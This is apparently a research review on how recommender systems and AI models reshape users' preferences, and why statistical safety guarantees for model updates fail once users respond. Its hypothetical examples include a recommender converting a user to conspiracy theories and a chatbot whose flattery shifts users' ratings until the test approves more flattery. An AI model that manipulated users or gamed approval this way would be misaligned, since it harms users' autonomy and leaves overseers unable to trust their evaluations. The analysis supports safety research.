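The same objective can move a person away from their initial preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that maximizes his initial reward encourages him to become a poet and remain one. Once he is a poet, Derek dislikes the life and assigns it a reward of −10 at every step, but the assistant ignores this because it counts only his initial preferences. Changing the numbers can make his later self arbitrarily unhappy.

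Lock-in can also be gradual. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a user's values V, an assistant's record of those values M, and the values E that best suit current social conditions:

dV/dt = α(M − V) + w(E − V)
dM/dt = λ(V − M)

The assistant pulls the user towards its record with strength α, the user learns from experience at rate w, and the assistant updates its record at rate λ. If E moves at a steady speed v, the user ends up lagging behind it by

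(α + λ)v / (λw)

At the default values of α = λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05, the lag is 40v, twice the 20v of a user whose assistant exerts no pull. Raising α to 0.5 increases the lag to 120v. If α stays at 0.1 but the assistant updates five times as fast, the lag falls to 24v.

The gap between the user's values and the assistant's record is v/λ, which doesn't depend on α. A company that only checked how well its assistant matched its users would therefore get the same result whether the pull was weak or strong. Users wouldn't notice a problem either, since in this model they judge an assistant by the same match. The model is limited because it assumes that some values suit the times and that people learn them if left alone, whereas Alice's two selves disagree about which values are better.

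### A veto for every possible self

ParetoUD (Pareto-unambiguous desirability) is meant to avoid choosing between selves. A policy must be at least as good as inaction according to every self that some policy could produce. Among the policies that pass, the system must not choose one if another is at least as good for every self and better for at least one. Each self compares policies on its own scale, so the rule needs no common scale.

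The rule permits influence in the case of Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Each possible future Taylor prefers the career they chose, but both agree with present Taylor that either career is better than remaining undecided. An assistant may therefore encourage either one.

In Bob's case, the rule permits only inaction, because original Bob loses 110 whenever the system shows him a conspiracy theory. Selves that nobody intends to create also have a veto. Suppose the system could show Bob a fact-check. Original Bob rates the fact-check at 20 and seeing nothing at 10, so he prefers the fact-check. Conspiracist Bob rates them at −150 and −100, so he prefers nothing. The rule therefore forbids the fact-check, even if Bob has never seen a conspiracy theory.

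*Constructive Alignment* objects that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction in real situations. It also claims that inaction always satisfies the rule, but inaction fails in Taylor's case because both careers are better than inaction for every self. Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule is conservative. Where only inaction satisfies it, they suggest asking whether anyone should build the system at all.

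### Two correct bounds that disagree

A guarantee that limits the share of users dissatisfied with an update has to specify whether it counts their preferences from before the update or after it. Suppose a company sets the limit at 5% and tests an update on 10,000 random users, all of whom say beforehand that they would hate to become conspiracy theorists. The update turns 8% of them into conspiracy theorists and leaves the others unchanged. Afterwards, the 8% are delighted and nobody complains, so the update meets the limit if the company counts the users' later preferences but exceeds it if the company counts their earlier ones.

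With a margin of 1.2 percentage points, the company can state with 95% confidence that at most 1.2% of users are dissatisfied, as judged by their later selves. It can state with the same confidence that at least 6.8% are dissatisfied, as judged by their earlier selves. The update therefore passes only if the later selves' judgment is the standard. A larger sample would shrink both margins, but the two figures would still differ because they measure different things.

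The company could require the update to pass by both standards. This would increase the statistical margin only a little. Testing the limit for ten selves at once, for example, would raise it from 1.2 to about 1.6 points. The bigger drawback is that any one self could then block an update, as with ParetoUD.

Some safety limits depend less on who judges. The news app's limit on false beliefs counts errors of fact, so a false belief still counts even if the reader has grown fond of it. But such a limit doesn't cover a reader who comes to want different things without believing anything false.

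The choice of judge also matters for groups. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (2024) points out that less diverse preferences may be easier to satisfy, so a system could gain by making people more alike or by changing who belongs to the group. A guarantee that counts only current users' preferences leaves out those of people who left because of the update.

### Weighing earlier and later selves

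Philosophers debated these choices long before recommender systems existed. As Carroll and colleagues recount, Parfit denied that people can evaluate their lives from outside time, because every evaluation is made at a particular moment. L. A. Paul argued in 2014 that some experiences change people so deeply that they have no rational basis for choosing them in advance. Tomašev and colleagues draw on Paul's work to argue against anchoring people to their current values, since this could prevent such experiences.

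Carroll and colleagues group Agnes Callard with Paul, but Callard is more optimistic. In *Aspiration* (2018), she argues that people can work rationally towards values they don't yet fully grasp, as when a student takes a music class to learn to love music.

Richard Pettigrew proposed in 2019 that people should choose by a weighted average of what their past, present and future selves value. Applied to Bob, with weight w on his original self and 1 − w on his conspiracist self, doing nothing scores 110w − 100 per step and showing conspiracy theories scores 100 − 200w. With equal weights these scores are −45 and 0, so converting him scores higher. Doing nothing scores higher only if his original self has more than about 65% of the weight. Carroll and colleagues regard Pettigrew's approach as progress, but they find it unclear how to set the weights and note that reassessing them at every decision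 could lead to inconsistent plans.

Another option is to ask what the person would want if better informed. This could settle Bob's case if the theories he believes are false. But *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that this approach leaves open how to help people whose informed preferences also change.

### Judging how the change came about

Carroll and colleagues argue that the rewards alone may not determine which self should judge. They imagine Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer that can nudge her to exercise. When tired, Diana gives 10 to being left alone and −100 to a nudge. Once energized, she gives them −100 and 100. This process is mathematically identical to Bob's, including the rewards. Anyone who wants the trainer to nudge Diana but doesn't want the recommender to convert Bob must therefore rely on information that the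 model leaves out.

The two cases could differ in how the change happens. Ammann, in *Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, considers a change in values illegitimate if people cannot determine it themselves and correct its course, or if something significantly impedes their ability to do so. Diana may have hired the trainer herself and be able to switch it off, whereas Bob may not know that the system is choosing what he sees.

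Ammann counts preference change driven by a firm's performative power as illegitimate, because users play no meaningful part in it and the ordering of recommendations makes it harder for them to change course. She expects such change to simplify people's values. For example, an assistant might improve its score by narrowing someone's tastes to burgers and fries. A commenter who had worked on preference shifts in recommenders replied that influencing people doesn't always make them more predictable. Clickbait can raise the chance of a click now and make a user harder to predict later. The commenter added that even a benevolent company would face the problem, because nobody knows how to specify exactly which changes are legitimate.

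The commenter also distinguished accidental side effects from influence that a system has an incentive to cause. Ammann answered that the distinction depends on what one counts as part of the optimizer. A recommender may optimize only one step ahead while the business around it favours whatever keeps users profitable.

*The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) also judges influence by its method. It contrasts rhetoric, which aims to convince an audience for a given purpose, with philosophical inquiry in the Socratic tradition. It considers such inquiry the only general model so far for systematically changing people's views while preserving their autonomy. An assistant that used rhetoric to talk Bob out of a conspiracy theory might fail this standard even if the theory was false.

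*Who's in Charge?* (2026) provides a rubric for judging such influence in real conversations. It covers cases where an AI changes what users consider right or wrong in ways that don't reflect their authentic values, for instance when they uncritically adopt its confident moral verdicts. A reader can look for signs of critical thought in the transcript, but deciding which values are authentic is harder and may again mean choosing between a user's earlier and later selves.

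*Constructive Alignment* proposes five limits to be used together. One is that the person's final self should not strongly prefer an available alternative to what happened. Bob's conversion meets this requirement, since conspiracist Bob approves of it, so the other limits have to protect him. Another is the cap on influence described earlier, which applies to the change at each step and to the total. A third forbids the system from increasing factual errors in beliefs that shape preferences. A fourth restricts conflict between a person's short-term wants and deeper values, and a fifth favours keeping options open when the system is unsure what the person wants. The paper acknowledges that these are normative choices. It also warns against always using no intervention as the baseline for judging a system, because someone with an addiction may need intervention to regain control.

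Carroll and colleagues leave open the possibility that AI can assist people acceptably. People generally manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of what is best for someone who changes, and societies combine different people's preferences despite proofs that no method is perfect. AI assistants might also make acceptable trade-offs without being optimal by any formula. This is a reasonable reply to the demand for a perfect objective, but an update guarantee still needs a definition of unacceptable change before testing begins, or the engineers won't know what to count.

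*The Intercepted Self* (2025) discusses the practical rule that an assistant should ask permission before acting for the user in a new way. This protects people from changes they would refuse when asked. But their answer depends on when the assistant asks. Alice, for example, first told her assistant to refuse fast food and later told it to order some.

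## Update guarantees that assume users do not respond

After a company has decided whose preferences count and set a limit, it has to show before release that an update will stay within that limit. Researchers have developed several rigorous methods for this, which work well when people behave the same way whichever model is in use, but each method relies on that assumption.

### Testing a candidate on logged data

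Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, designed an algorithm that replaces a policy only when the data show that the new one is good enough. The company chooses a minimum performance and an error probability δ, and the algorithm returns a policy below that minimum with probability at most δ. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, extended the idea to any bad behaviour that a company can measure. Let D be the data, *a* the training algorithm, and g a score that is above zero when a model's behaviour is unacceptable. The requirement is

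Pr(g(*a*(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

They call algorithms that meet it *Seldonian*, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. A typical one works as follows:

1. Split the data into two parts.
2. Use one part to choose a single candidate that should perform well and pass the test.
3. Use the other part to compute a high-confidence bound on g for that candidate, for example with Hoeffding's inequality.
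4. Return the candidate if the bound is acceptable. Otherwise return "No Solution Found", which leaves the current policy in place.

The split prevents candidates from passing by luck. If the algorithm tested two candidates on the same data and accepted either one that passed, its error probability could reach 2δ.

The old policy produced the data, so the algorithm must estimate how the candidate would have performed. It uses *importance sampling*, which gives more weight to logged sequences of events that the candidate would have made more likely. For each action in a sequence, it divides the candidate's probability of taking that action by the old policy's probability, then multiplies these ratios to get the sequence's weight. The weighted average is an unbiased estimate of the candidate's performance, as long as the old policy had some chance of taking every action the candidate might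 take.

Because a few weights can be enormous, Thomas and colleagues cap each weighted result at a constant c. Capping can only lower the average, so they still get a valid lower bound on performance:

average − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)) − √(2s² ln(2/δ) / n)

Here n is the number of sequences, and the average and the variance s² are those of the capped results.

In 200 simulated trials of diabetes treatment, the 2019 algorithm never changed the insulin policy in a way that made low blood sugar more common. An ordinary algorithm often did, even though its objective penalized low blood sugar. On the records of 43,303 Brazilian students, standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The Seldonian versions kept the difference between the average errors for men and women within 0.05, with a probability of about 95%.

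These guarantees all require the future to resemble the past. The 2015 paper assumes that users' starting states, their reactions and the resulting rewards all follow fixed mechanisms, and says that its guarantees are only approximate if those mechanisms change. The 2019 paper leaves open whether guarantees could hold when future data differ slightly from the training data.

### Influence that these tests do count

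Users can change even when the mechanisms are fixed. A logged sequence can cover many sessions with one user, and the user's tastes can be part of a hidden state. If a recommendation in the first week changes what someone clicks on in the fifth, the logs contain examples of this and importance sampling accounts for them.

*Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) applies this approach to effects that take years to appear. In the paper's example, a bank records applicants' savings rates two years after its lending decisions. It then tests whether a new model would leave a disadvantaged group worse off than the old one did.

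Longer sequences capture more influence but sharply reduce the number of readers whose data can be used. Suppose the old news app put a crime story at the top of each session with probability ½, and the candidate would always do so. Over 10 sessions, only one reader in 1,024 would have seen a crime story at the top every time. That reader gets a weight of 1,024 and everyone else gets 0, so only about 10 of 10,000 readers count toward the estimate. For 30 sessions, the app would need more than a billion readers to expect one such case.

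The method also can't account for influence that depends on how the model treats everyone else. Weber and colleagues assume that, for a person with given characteristics who receives a given prediction, the distribution of later effects is the same whichever model made the prediction. This assumption could fail for a bank if a new model approves so many loans in one town that house prices rise, changing how each loan affects its recipient. It could also fail for the news app if a crime story affects readers more when all their friends have seen it too, which was not the case for any reader in the old logs.

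Weber and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee holds only if the world has not changed between data collection and deployment, an assumption they say becomes less reasonable the longer an effect takes to measure. Endogenous shift therefore invalidates these tests when a model's influence lasts longer than the logged sequences, spreads between people, or changes the population that new users come from.

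### Forecasting users who drift on their own

Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, handle exogenous drift with a method called SPIN. It aims to ensure that a new policy will do at least as well as a known safe one at a chosen future time:

Pr(ρ(new, k + h) ≥ ρ(safe, k + h)) ≥ 1 − α

Here ρ is expected performance, k is the latest episode, h is how many episodes ahead the company wants to look, and α is the permitted error probability.

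SPIN uses importance sampling to estimate how each policy would have performed in every past episode. It then fits a curve, which can include seasonal patterns, to each policy's estimates and extends it into the future. To measure uncertainty, it repeatedly flips the signs of the curve's errors at random, refits the curve, and records how much the forecast varies. It accepts the new policy only if the bottom of its forecast range lies above the top of the safe policy's range.

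In a simulated recommender whose users' interests followed a seasonal cycle, SPIN violated the safety requirement about 5% to 7% of the time, against a target error rate of 5%. A simpler test that ignored the drift violated it 12% to 20% of the time. That test did worst when interests changed slowly. Faster changes made the data so noisy that the test seldom approved any update, which kept users safe.

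Chandak and colleagues limit their method to drift that past actions don't affect and to performance that changes without sudden jumps. Endogenous shift violates the first condition and may violate the second. At the news app, the click rate would stay at 40% through years of data collected under a prediction of 0, so the method would forecast 40%. If the company then deployed a prediction of 0.4, the rate would rise to 60%. A curve fitted to the earlier data would miss this rise because the deployment causes it.

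### Guarantees for the next user

*Conformal prediction* attaches a range of answers to each prediction, so that the true answer falls outside the range no more often than a chosen rate. It works with any model and any data distribution. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended it to other kinds of loss. Let λ be a caution setting such that raising it never increases the loss L, and let B be the largest possible loss. After measuring the losses of n test users, the company chooses the lowest λ for which

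(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The expected loss for the next user is then at most α. Suppose the news app has a filter for false stories, and the loss is 1 if a false story reaches a user and 0 otherwise. With 999 test users and α set to 5%, the company picks the loosest filter setting at which false stories reach at most 49 of them, because (49 + 1)/1,000 is 5%.

The proof requires the 999 test users and the next user to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of arrival was equally likely. The next user is then equally likely to be any of the 1,000, so their expected loss is the average over the group. The added B keeps this average within the limit even if the next user suffers the largest possible loss.

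But once the company turns the filter on, the next user is the first to experience it. If readers respond by seeking out the kinds of false story that the filter misses, that user is no longer interchangeable with the earlier 999. Even a small response could matter because the method can leave the average error just below the limit. In 1,000 trials on images of gut polyps, the model missed an average of 9.87% of each polyp, against a limit of 10%.

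*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) drops the requirement that more caution never increases the loss. The method tries many settings and calculates a *p-value* for each, which is an upper bound on the probability of such good results if the setting actually broke the limit. After a correction for the number of settings, the chosen one meets the limit with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof assumes that the test data are independent draws from the same distribution that the model will face in use.

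### Certifying a region of models

*Provably Safe Model Updates*, by Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), certifies a whole region of models in advance. Let φ(θ, x, y) be a score for model θ on one data point, with lower scores being better. They look for the largest connected region T around the current model such that

average of φ(θ′, x, y) over P ≤ δ for every θ′ in T

P is a fixed data distribution and δ is the limit on the score. If a later update would leave T, the company moves it back to the nearest model in T. The limit then holds whatever data or training method produced the update, even if an adversary chose the data. The method uses simple shapes such as boxes to make the search feasible, and it allows for sampling error when estimating the average.

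The guarantee covers any change in the model, provided P stays fixed. Suppose the news app has settled at a prediction of 0.8, with 80% of users clicking, and its engineers require a squared error of at most 0.20. On existing data, the error of a prediction θ is 0.16 + (θ − 0.8)², so the certified region runs from 0.6 to 1. Once users respond to the prediction, the error is 0.4 − 0.3θ, which exceeds 0.20 for every prediction below about 0.67. An update to 0.6 would be inside the certified region but have an error of 0.22.

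### Planning when to update

In *Safe Meta-Policy Design with Risk Control*, Zhou, Li and Zhu (2026) plan a schedule of updates before the company has trained the later candidates. They call an update unsafe if the new policy performs worse on average than the one it replaces. Their schedule maximizes average performance while keeping the expected number of unsafe updates within a limit ε.

For every pair of dates i and j, the method uses past training runs to estimate the value of keeping policy i in place until j and the probability that policy j is worse than policy i. It then chooses when to update by dynamic programming, which builds the best long schedule from the best shorter ones. A longer wait makes the next candidate more likely to be a real improvement. The necessary wait grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, where ε is the risk budget, so a much stricter budget need not cause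 a much longer delay. In a simulation where improvement was large relative to noise, the schedule with a budget of 0.01 captured 82% of the gain from updating every period, compared with 53% for the best fixed interval.

Zhou and colleagues assume that releasing a policy doesn't affect the data that will train later ones. This is plausible for their data, which come from a trial of stroke drugs, because one patient's response to aspirin doesn't depend on how doctors treated earlier patients. If users do respond, the value of keeping policy i until date j depends on what those users saw before policy i. Dynamic programming requires the company to value each part of the schedule separately, which it can then no longer do.

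### An approved update that breaks the limit

Suppose the news app currently predicts 0 and its engineers require that at most 50% of users click on sensational stories. They observe 1,000 users, of whom 400 click. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 3.9 percentage points, so with 95% confidence the click rate is at most 43.9%. They fit a new model to these data, and it predicts 0.4. Assuming that users don't respond to the model, the engineers conclude that the limit will hold and approve the update. After deployment, the click rate rises to 60%.

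A stricter test would not have stopped the update from breaking the limit, because the p-value used in *Learn then Test* is below two in a billion for these data. With 100,000 observations, the upper bound would be 40.4%, even further from the true rate of 60%. With fewer than 150 observations and the same observed rate, the margin would have exceeded 10 points and the test would have rejected the update.

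The test data come from the old model's users, but the limit applies to the new model's users. This is the gap described earlier, and here it is 20 points. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) warns that fairness guarantees can fail in the same way when deploying a policy changes the population.

Importance sampling would correct the error if people simply click on whatever is at the top of the page and the old app sometimes put sensational stories there at random. The logs would then show how prominence affects clicks. But short logs would not show a rise that comes from months of exposure or from readers influencing each other.

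Reusing old test data can make the problem worse. Thomas and colleagues recommend a version of their algorithm that reuses data from earlier tests to get tighter bounds, and SPIN also reuses earlier data. If the news app combined 1,000 observations from before the update with 1,000 from after it, the average click rate would be 50%, which is wrong for both periods.

### When the old policy is the standard

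Many update guarantees ensure only that a new policy is no worse than the current one. Chandak and colleagues point out that the current policy's future performance is also unknown, so SPIN forecasts the performance of both policies. When users respond, the current policy's future performance also depends on which policy the company deploys.

Suppose the news app's model predicts 1, which leads 90% of users to click, so its squared error is 0.10. The company replaces it with a model that predicts 0.8, and the click rate falls to 80%. If the engineers now test both models on current users, the old one has an error of 0.20 and the new one 0.16, so the update appears to have reduced the error. But if the company had kept the old model, its error would still be 0.10.

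Endogenous shift can also make it unsafe to return to the old policy. Weber and colleagues always treat "No Solution Found" as an acceptable result because it means the algorithm has made no change. But a policy that was safe last year may no longer be safe if its users have changed. If readers' interest never falls, as in an earlier example, one update permanently raises the click rate to 60%, and even the original model then exceeds the 50% limit.

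### Ratings from people the system has changed

The 2019 paper by Thomas and colleagues presents it as an advantage that a company only needs to recognize undesirable behaviour, not predict which policies cause it. But if the company relies on users to recognize that behaviour, a system that changes users' judgment also changes the test for undesirable behaviour.

Suppose a chatbot flatters users in half of its answers. At first, users approve of 70% of honest answers and 60% of flattering ones, for an average of 65%. After a year, they have come to expect flattery and now approve of 50% of honest answers and 80% of flattering ones. The average is still 65%, so the company notices no change.

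The company then tests an update that always flatters users. Current users approve of 80% of its answers, so it easily meets the requirement to do no worse than the present chatbot. A year earlier, the same users would have approved of only 60%, and the update would have failed. Collecting new data can't fix this, because the test already correctly measures the approval of people whose standards the chatbot has changed. As with Bob's conversion to conspiracy theories, the company has to decide whether to use the users' earlier or current judgment before it can interpret the result.

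### Small updates that add up

A 5% error probability applies to each test separately. The 2015 paper by Thomas and colleagues stated that if each test has error probability δ, the probability of approving at least one bad policy over k rounds is at most 2δ. Thomas's 2017 *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* corrected this bound to kδ. If a company tests an update every month at the 5% level, its bound on the probability of approving at least one bad update is therefore 60% after a year. After 20 months the bound reaches 100%, so there is no guarantee.

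If the company knows how many updates it will test, it can solve this problem by dividing the 5% by that number and using the result for each test. With 12 tests of 1,000 observations each, the margin grows only from 3.9 to 5.2 points.

Updates can also add up to a large change when no test makes an error. Suppose the news app may release any update that raises the click rate by at most 6 percentage points over the current model, and its engineers can measure each update's effect perfectly. They raise the prediction from 0 in steps of 0.1. Each update adds 5 points to the click rate, so it passes. After eight updates, the click rate has doubled from 40% to 80%.

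Comparing each update with the original model would have prevented this. Thomas and colleagues kept the minimum performance fixed at the initial policy's level in their experiments, though they also allow users to update it. Over several years, however, exogenous drift makes the original 40% a poor guide to what users would now do without the app, so the company would need to estimate the inaction baseline instead.

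The budget in Zhou and colleagues' method doesn't prevent gradual change either, because an update is classed as unsafe only by comparison with the policy it replaces. They also acknowledge that the budget limits how often harmful updates occur but not how harmful they are.

### Results that hold even if users respond

Users' responses don't change what a model does with a fixed input. If engineers check a classifier's decisions on 10,000 stored messages, the same classifier will make the same decisions on those messages next year, apart from small numerical variations. A certified region also remains valid for the distribution on which the company computed it.

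In *Where Did the Update Go?*, Usama and Qadir (2026) develop such a test for language models. Before training, the developer declares which inputs the update should affect. After training, the developer runs the old and new models on other inputs and counts how often their decisions differ. The developer doesn't need to know the correct answers, and can check the results at any time without weakening the guarantee.

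Many updates changed far more than intended. Among updates meant to affect one subject or policy, only about 7% to 36% of the changed decisions fell within the declared scope. One medical update changed 9.9% of decisions on other subjects, but it would have passed an accuracy test because accuracy on those subjects rose by 1.1 points.

These results can also limit how much change accumulates over several updates. If each of four updates alters at most 5% of decisions outside its declared scope, the first and last models can differ on at most 20% of the same inputs, excluding any that an update was meant to affect. The test works only for outputs that amount to a decision, such as a choice among options. In open-ended chat, processing the requests in different batches changed the substance of 11% to 21% of an unchanged model's responses, and no update passed the test.

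Even when a model's decisions are fixed, an average over users' requests can change. Suppose an update alters 1% of decisions on most topics but 30% on one topic that makes up 2% of requests. Overall, it alters about 1.6% of decisions. If users' growing interest in that topic raises its share to 20% of requests, the overall rate rises to 6.8%, although neither the old model nor the updated one has changed. A separate limit for each topic would still hold, as long as the requests within each topic stayed similar.

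Statements about the logged period also remain true. The upper bound of 43.9% correctly describes the news app's users while the app was predicting 0. A bank can estimate how past applicants would have fared under a different model, provided it keeps to the conditions under which it collected the data. The error comes from applying either result to people who have lived with a new model.

Finally, engineers can repeat the test on fresh data from the deployed model. After the news app deploys a prediction of 0.4, another 1,000 observations would show that 60% of users click, with a lower bound of 56.1%. Engineers would then know that the model breaks the limit, but only after deploying it. If users change gradually, the result also applies only to the time of the test, and later changes may take a long time to detect.

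The table shows what happens if the app keeps retraining and uses 1,000 fresh observations each time to predict the next model's click rate. For simplicity, we assume each observed rate equals the true one.

| Retraining | Click rate in test data | Upper bound | Click rate after deployment | Does the bound hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 43.9% | 60% | No |
| 2 | 60% | 63.9% | 70% | No |
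| 3 | 70% | 73.9% | 75% | No |
| 4 | 75% | 78.9% | 77.5% | Yes |
| 5 | 77.5% | 81.4% | 78.8% | Yes |

The bound starts to hold at the fourth retraining because each update changes users by less than the margin for sampling error. With 100,000 observations per round, the margin would be so small that the bound would fail for the first six retrainings. Once the model is performatively stable, the test data come from the right distribution, so the ordinary test is valid again. It shows that 80% of users click, far above the 50% limit.

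## Update guarantees that allow for the system's influence

The news app's update broke the 50% limit because the engineers didn't account for how much the click rate would change once users responded to the new model. They can't measure that change before the release, but they can bound it if they know how strongly users respond and keep each update small.

### A margin for users' responses

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, turn this idea into a procedure for systems with a single caution setting λ, such as a lender's threshold for approving loans automatically. On any fixed data, raising λ never increases the loss. The company starts at a setting that it knows is safe and relaxes it in rounds. In each round it collects data under the current setting and moves to the lowest λ for which

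average loss + sampling margin + τ × (current λ − new λ) ≤ α

The average loss is calculated by applying the new setting to the current users' data, and α is the limit on the expected loss. The third term is a margin for users' response, and it grows with the size of the step. Without it, this would be an ordinary test that assumes users don't respond.

The company chooses τ, which must be at least as large as the sensitivity γ. Li and colleagues define sensitivity on losses instead of on the data themselves. If two settings differ by r, the losses on the resulting data, scored in the same way, have distributions at most γr apart in Wasserstein-1 distance. The proof that each step is safe is short:

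1. With the chosen probability, the new setting's expected loss on current users is at most the observed average plus the sampling margin.
2. After deployment, users respond. This can raise the expected loss by at most γ times the step.
3. Since τ is at least γ, the third term covers that rise, and the loss stays within α.

The company fixes the maximum number of rounds in advance and divides its error probability by that number, so the guarantee covers every setting along the way, not only the last. The procedure stops when a step becomes smaller than a preset minimum, and the final loss is then within a chosen distance of α. This distance is always more than twice the sampling margin, so a company with little data has to stop well short of its limit.

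At the news app, lowering λ corresponds to raising the prediction θ. After observing 400 clicks from 1,000 users, the engineers have an upper bound of 43.9% and a limit of 50%. That leaves about 6.1 percentage points for users' responses. The true sensitivity is 0.5, and the largest first step depends on the τ that the engineers choose:

| τ | Largest first step | Click rate after users respond |
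|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.245 | 52.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.123 | 46.1% |
| 1 | 0.061 | 43.1% |

With τ set to its true value of 0.5, the procedure rejects the retrained model that caused the problem, because moving to a prediction of 0.4 would require a total of 0.439 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.639. With τ set to half that, 0.25, even the first step breaks the limit.

After a step of 0.123, another test of 1,000 users would give an upper bound of 50%, so the app couldn't move further. The highest prediction that truly meets the limit is 0.2. With 100,000 users in the test, the first step could be 0.192. (The published theorem assumes a starting point with zero loss, and 40% of this app's users click even at a prediction of 0. The argument above only needs the starting point to be within the limit.)

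Engineers who update controllers for physical systems face a similar problem. Each controller changes the situations it encounters, so a safety threshold calibrated under one controller isn't valid for the next. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) corrects for this by adding an offset that depends on how far apart the two controllers are, much like τ times the step.

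### The credit experiment

Li and colleagues tested their procedure on a public set of credit records. A model estimates each applicant's risk of a serious delinquency. The lender automatically approves applicants whose estimated risk is at most 1 − λ and sends the rest to human review, so almost nobody is automatically approved when λ = 1. The loss is the share of all applicants who are automatically approved and then become delinquent. The simulated applicants lower their estimated risk by 0.3 whenever that gets them under the threshold, but their true risk stays the same.

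The loss limit was 0.3, with 2,000 applicants per round and an error probability of 10%. The sensitivity was at most 1.38. With τ at 1 or 2, almost every run ended with a loss between 0.218 and 0.3, as intended. A larger τ made the steps smaller and the process longer.

Some values of τ below 1.38 also worked, including 0.5 and 0.8. The failure rate did not rise above 10% until τ fell to somewhere between 0.5 and 0.2. The bound of 1.38 is for the worst part of the range, and the applicants' actual response was milder. But a company that picks a smaller τ because nothing has gone wrong so far no longer has a guarantee.

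The average loss can be low even when a few people are severely harmed, like the 2% of simulated users to whom a chatbot learned to give harmful advice. Li and colleagues therefore also prove a version of the guarantee that limits the average loss among the worst-affected 10%. If the loss is 1 for 2% of users and 0 for everyone else, the overall average is 0.02, but the average among the worst-affected 10% is 0.2. This version requires τ to be at least ten times the sensitivity, so for a given sensitivity each step can be only a tenth as large. In the credit experiment, it also used five times as many applicants per round.

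### What slow responses do to the margin

The procedure assumes that users have fully responded to one setting before the company tests the next. Suppose instead that the news app's readers move only a fifth of the way towards their eventual response each month, as in an earlier example, and that the engineers take a step every month with τ at 0.5. For simplicity, each test again finds the true rate:

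| Month | Click rate in test | Upper bound | New prediction | Eventual click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0% | 43.9% | 0.12 | 46.1% |
| 1 | 41.2% | 45.1% | 0.22 | 51.0% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 47.1% | 0.28 | 54.0% |
| 3 | 45.3% | 49.2% | 0.30 | 54.8% |
| 4 | 47.2% | 51.1% | 0.30 | 54.8% |

The second step makes it inevitable that the app will break its limit, even though τ is correct and the sampling error is zero. The test blocks further steps in month 4, but the published procedure never moves back to a more cautious setting, so the prediction stays at 0.30 and the click rate passes 50% in month 7.

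The engineers could wait several months between steps. They could also measure each step from the original model, whose users had settled, and require that 43.9% plus τ times the *total* change stay below 50%. This would have held the prediction at 0.12. But the margin τ doesn't cover exogenous drift. If an election raised interest by ten points while the app was at 0.12, the click rate would rise to 56%.

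### When the system only chooses what it sees

A company doesn't need to quantify how sensitive users are to its influence if it only influences which inputs appear in its data. For example, when a laboratory uses a model to pick the next protein to test, the model affects which proteins the laboratory measures but not how brightly a given protein glows.

Ordinary conformal prediction requires exchangeable data. Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, proved that this requirement is unnecessary in principle. Their method treats the values of all the data points, including the next one, as known, but the order in which they arrived as unknown. It then weights each point by the probability that it came last. The resulting prediction ranges contain the true answer as often as promised for any data distribution that has a probability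 density.

Computing the weights in full is usually impractical because it requires knowing the process and summing over every possible order, and 20 data points have more than two quintillion orders. The practical versions therefore assume that the outcome for a given input never changes. The unknown part of the calculation is then the same in every order and cancels out, leaving only the probability with which the system chose each input. The company knows these probabilities because it built the system. Considering only the last few choices reduces the computation further.

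In simulated searches for bright fluorescent proteins, a model repeatedly chose the next protein to test. Ordinary conformal ranges and ranges corrected for a single step of feedback both fell below the target coverage. The new ranges met the target in all five rounds with a simple model, and in all ten rounds with a neural network as long as the weights took the last three or four choices into account. But some of the neural network's ranges were infinitely wide and therefore useless. Limiting how strongly the model could favor particular proteins avoided this without losing coverage. Prinster and colleagues call the underlying tension between the change that control brings and the consistency that statistics requires the "control-consistency dilemma."

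For the news app, these methods would cover a recommender that changes which stories readers see, but not one that changes how a reader reacts to a given story, which is concept shift. Engineers might treat a reader's past exposure as part of the input, so that the reaction to a given input stays fixed. They would then need data on readers with the new kind of history, which isn't available before the release.

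*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same mathematics to decide how far an update may go. The company has data from a policy that it knows is safe and a new policy that it has optimized but never tried. It limits how many times more likely the updated system can be to take any action than the safe policy is, and uses the safe policy's data to find the loosest limit that keeps expected harm within bounds. A strict limit makes the system behave almost like the safe policy, while a loose one lets it behave like the new policy. In a molecular design task, a moderate limit improved the results because the system spent fewer tests on unusable candidates.

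The guarantee requires the company to know how each policy would choose its actions, which it does. A footnote also requires a stationary environment, which excludes users who change. The guarantee holds only on average. Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, aim for a high probability of safety in every round but prove this only in the limit as the number of rounds grows. They assume that the people or questions arriving in each round come from one fixed distribution, an assumption that fails if the system drives some readers away. They also need a fallback policy that stays safe, but a policy can stop being safe once its users have changed, as an earlier example showed.

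### Coverage at the stable model

Retraining under weak influence leads to a stable model, and a company might want its statements of uncertainty to be valid for that model. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) shows when this is possible. It studies *prediction sets*, which list the outcomes the company considers possible. A set's *coverage* is the probability that it contains the true outcome. For a click, three sets are worth considering: "click", "no click", and both. The set with both outcomes always contains the true one but gives the company no information.

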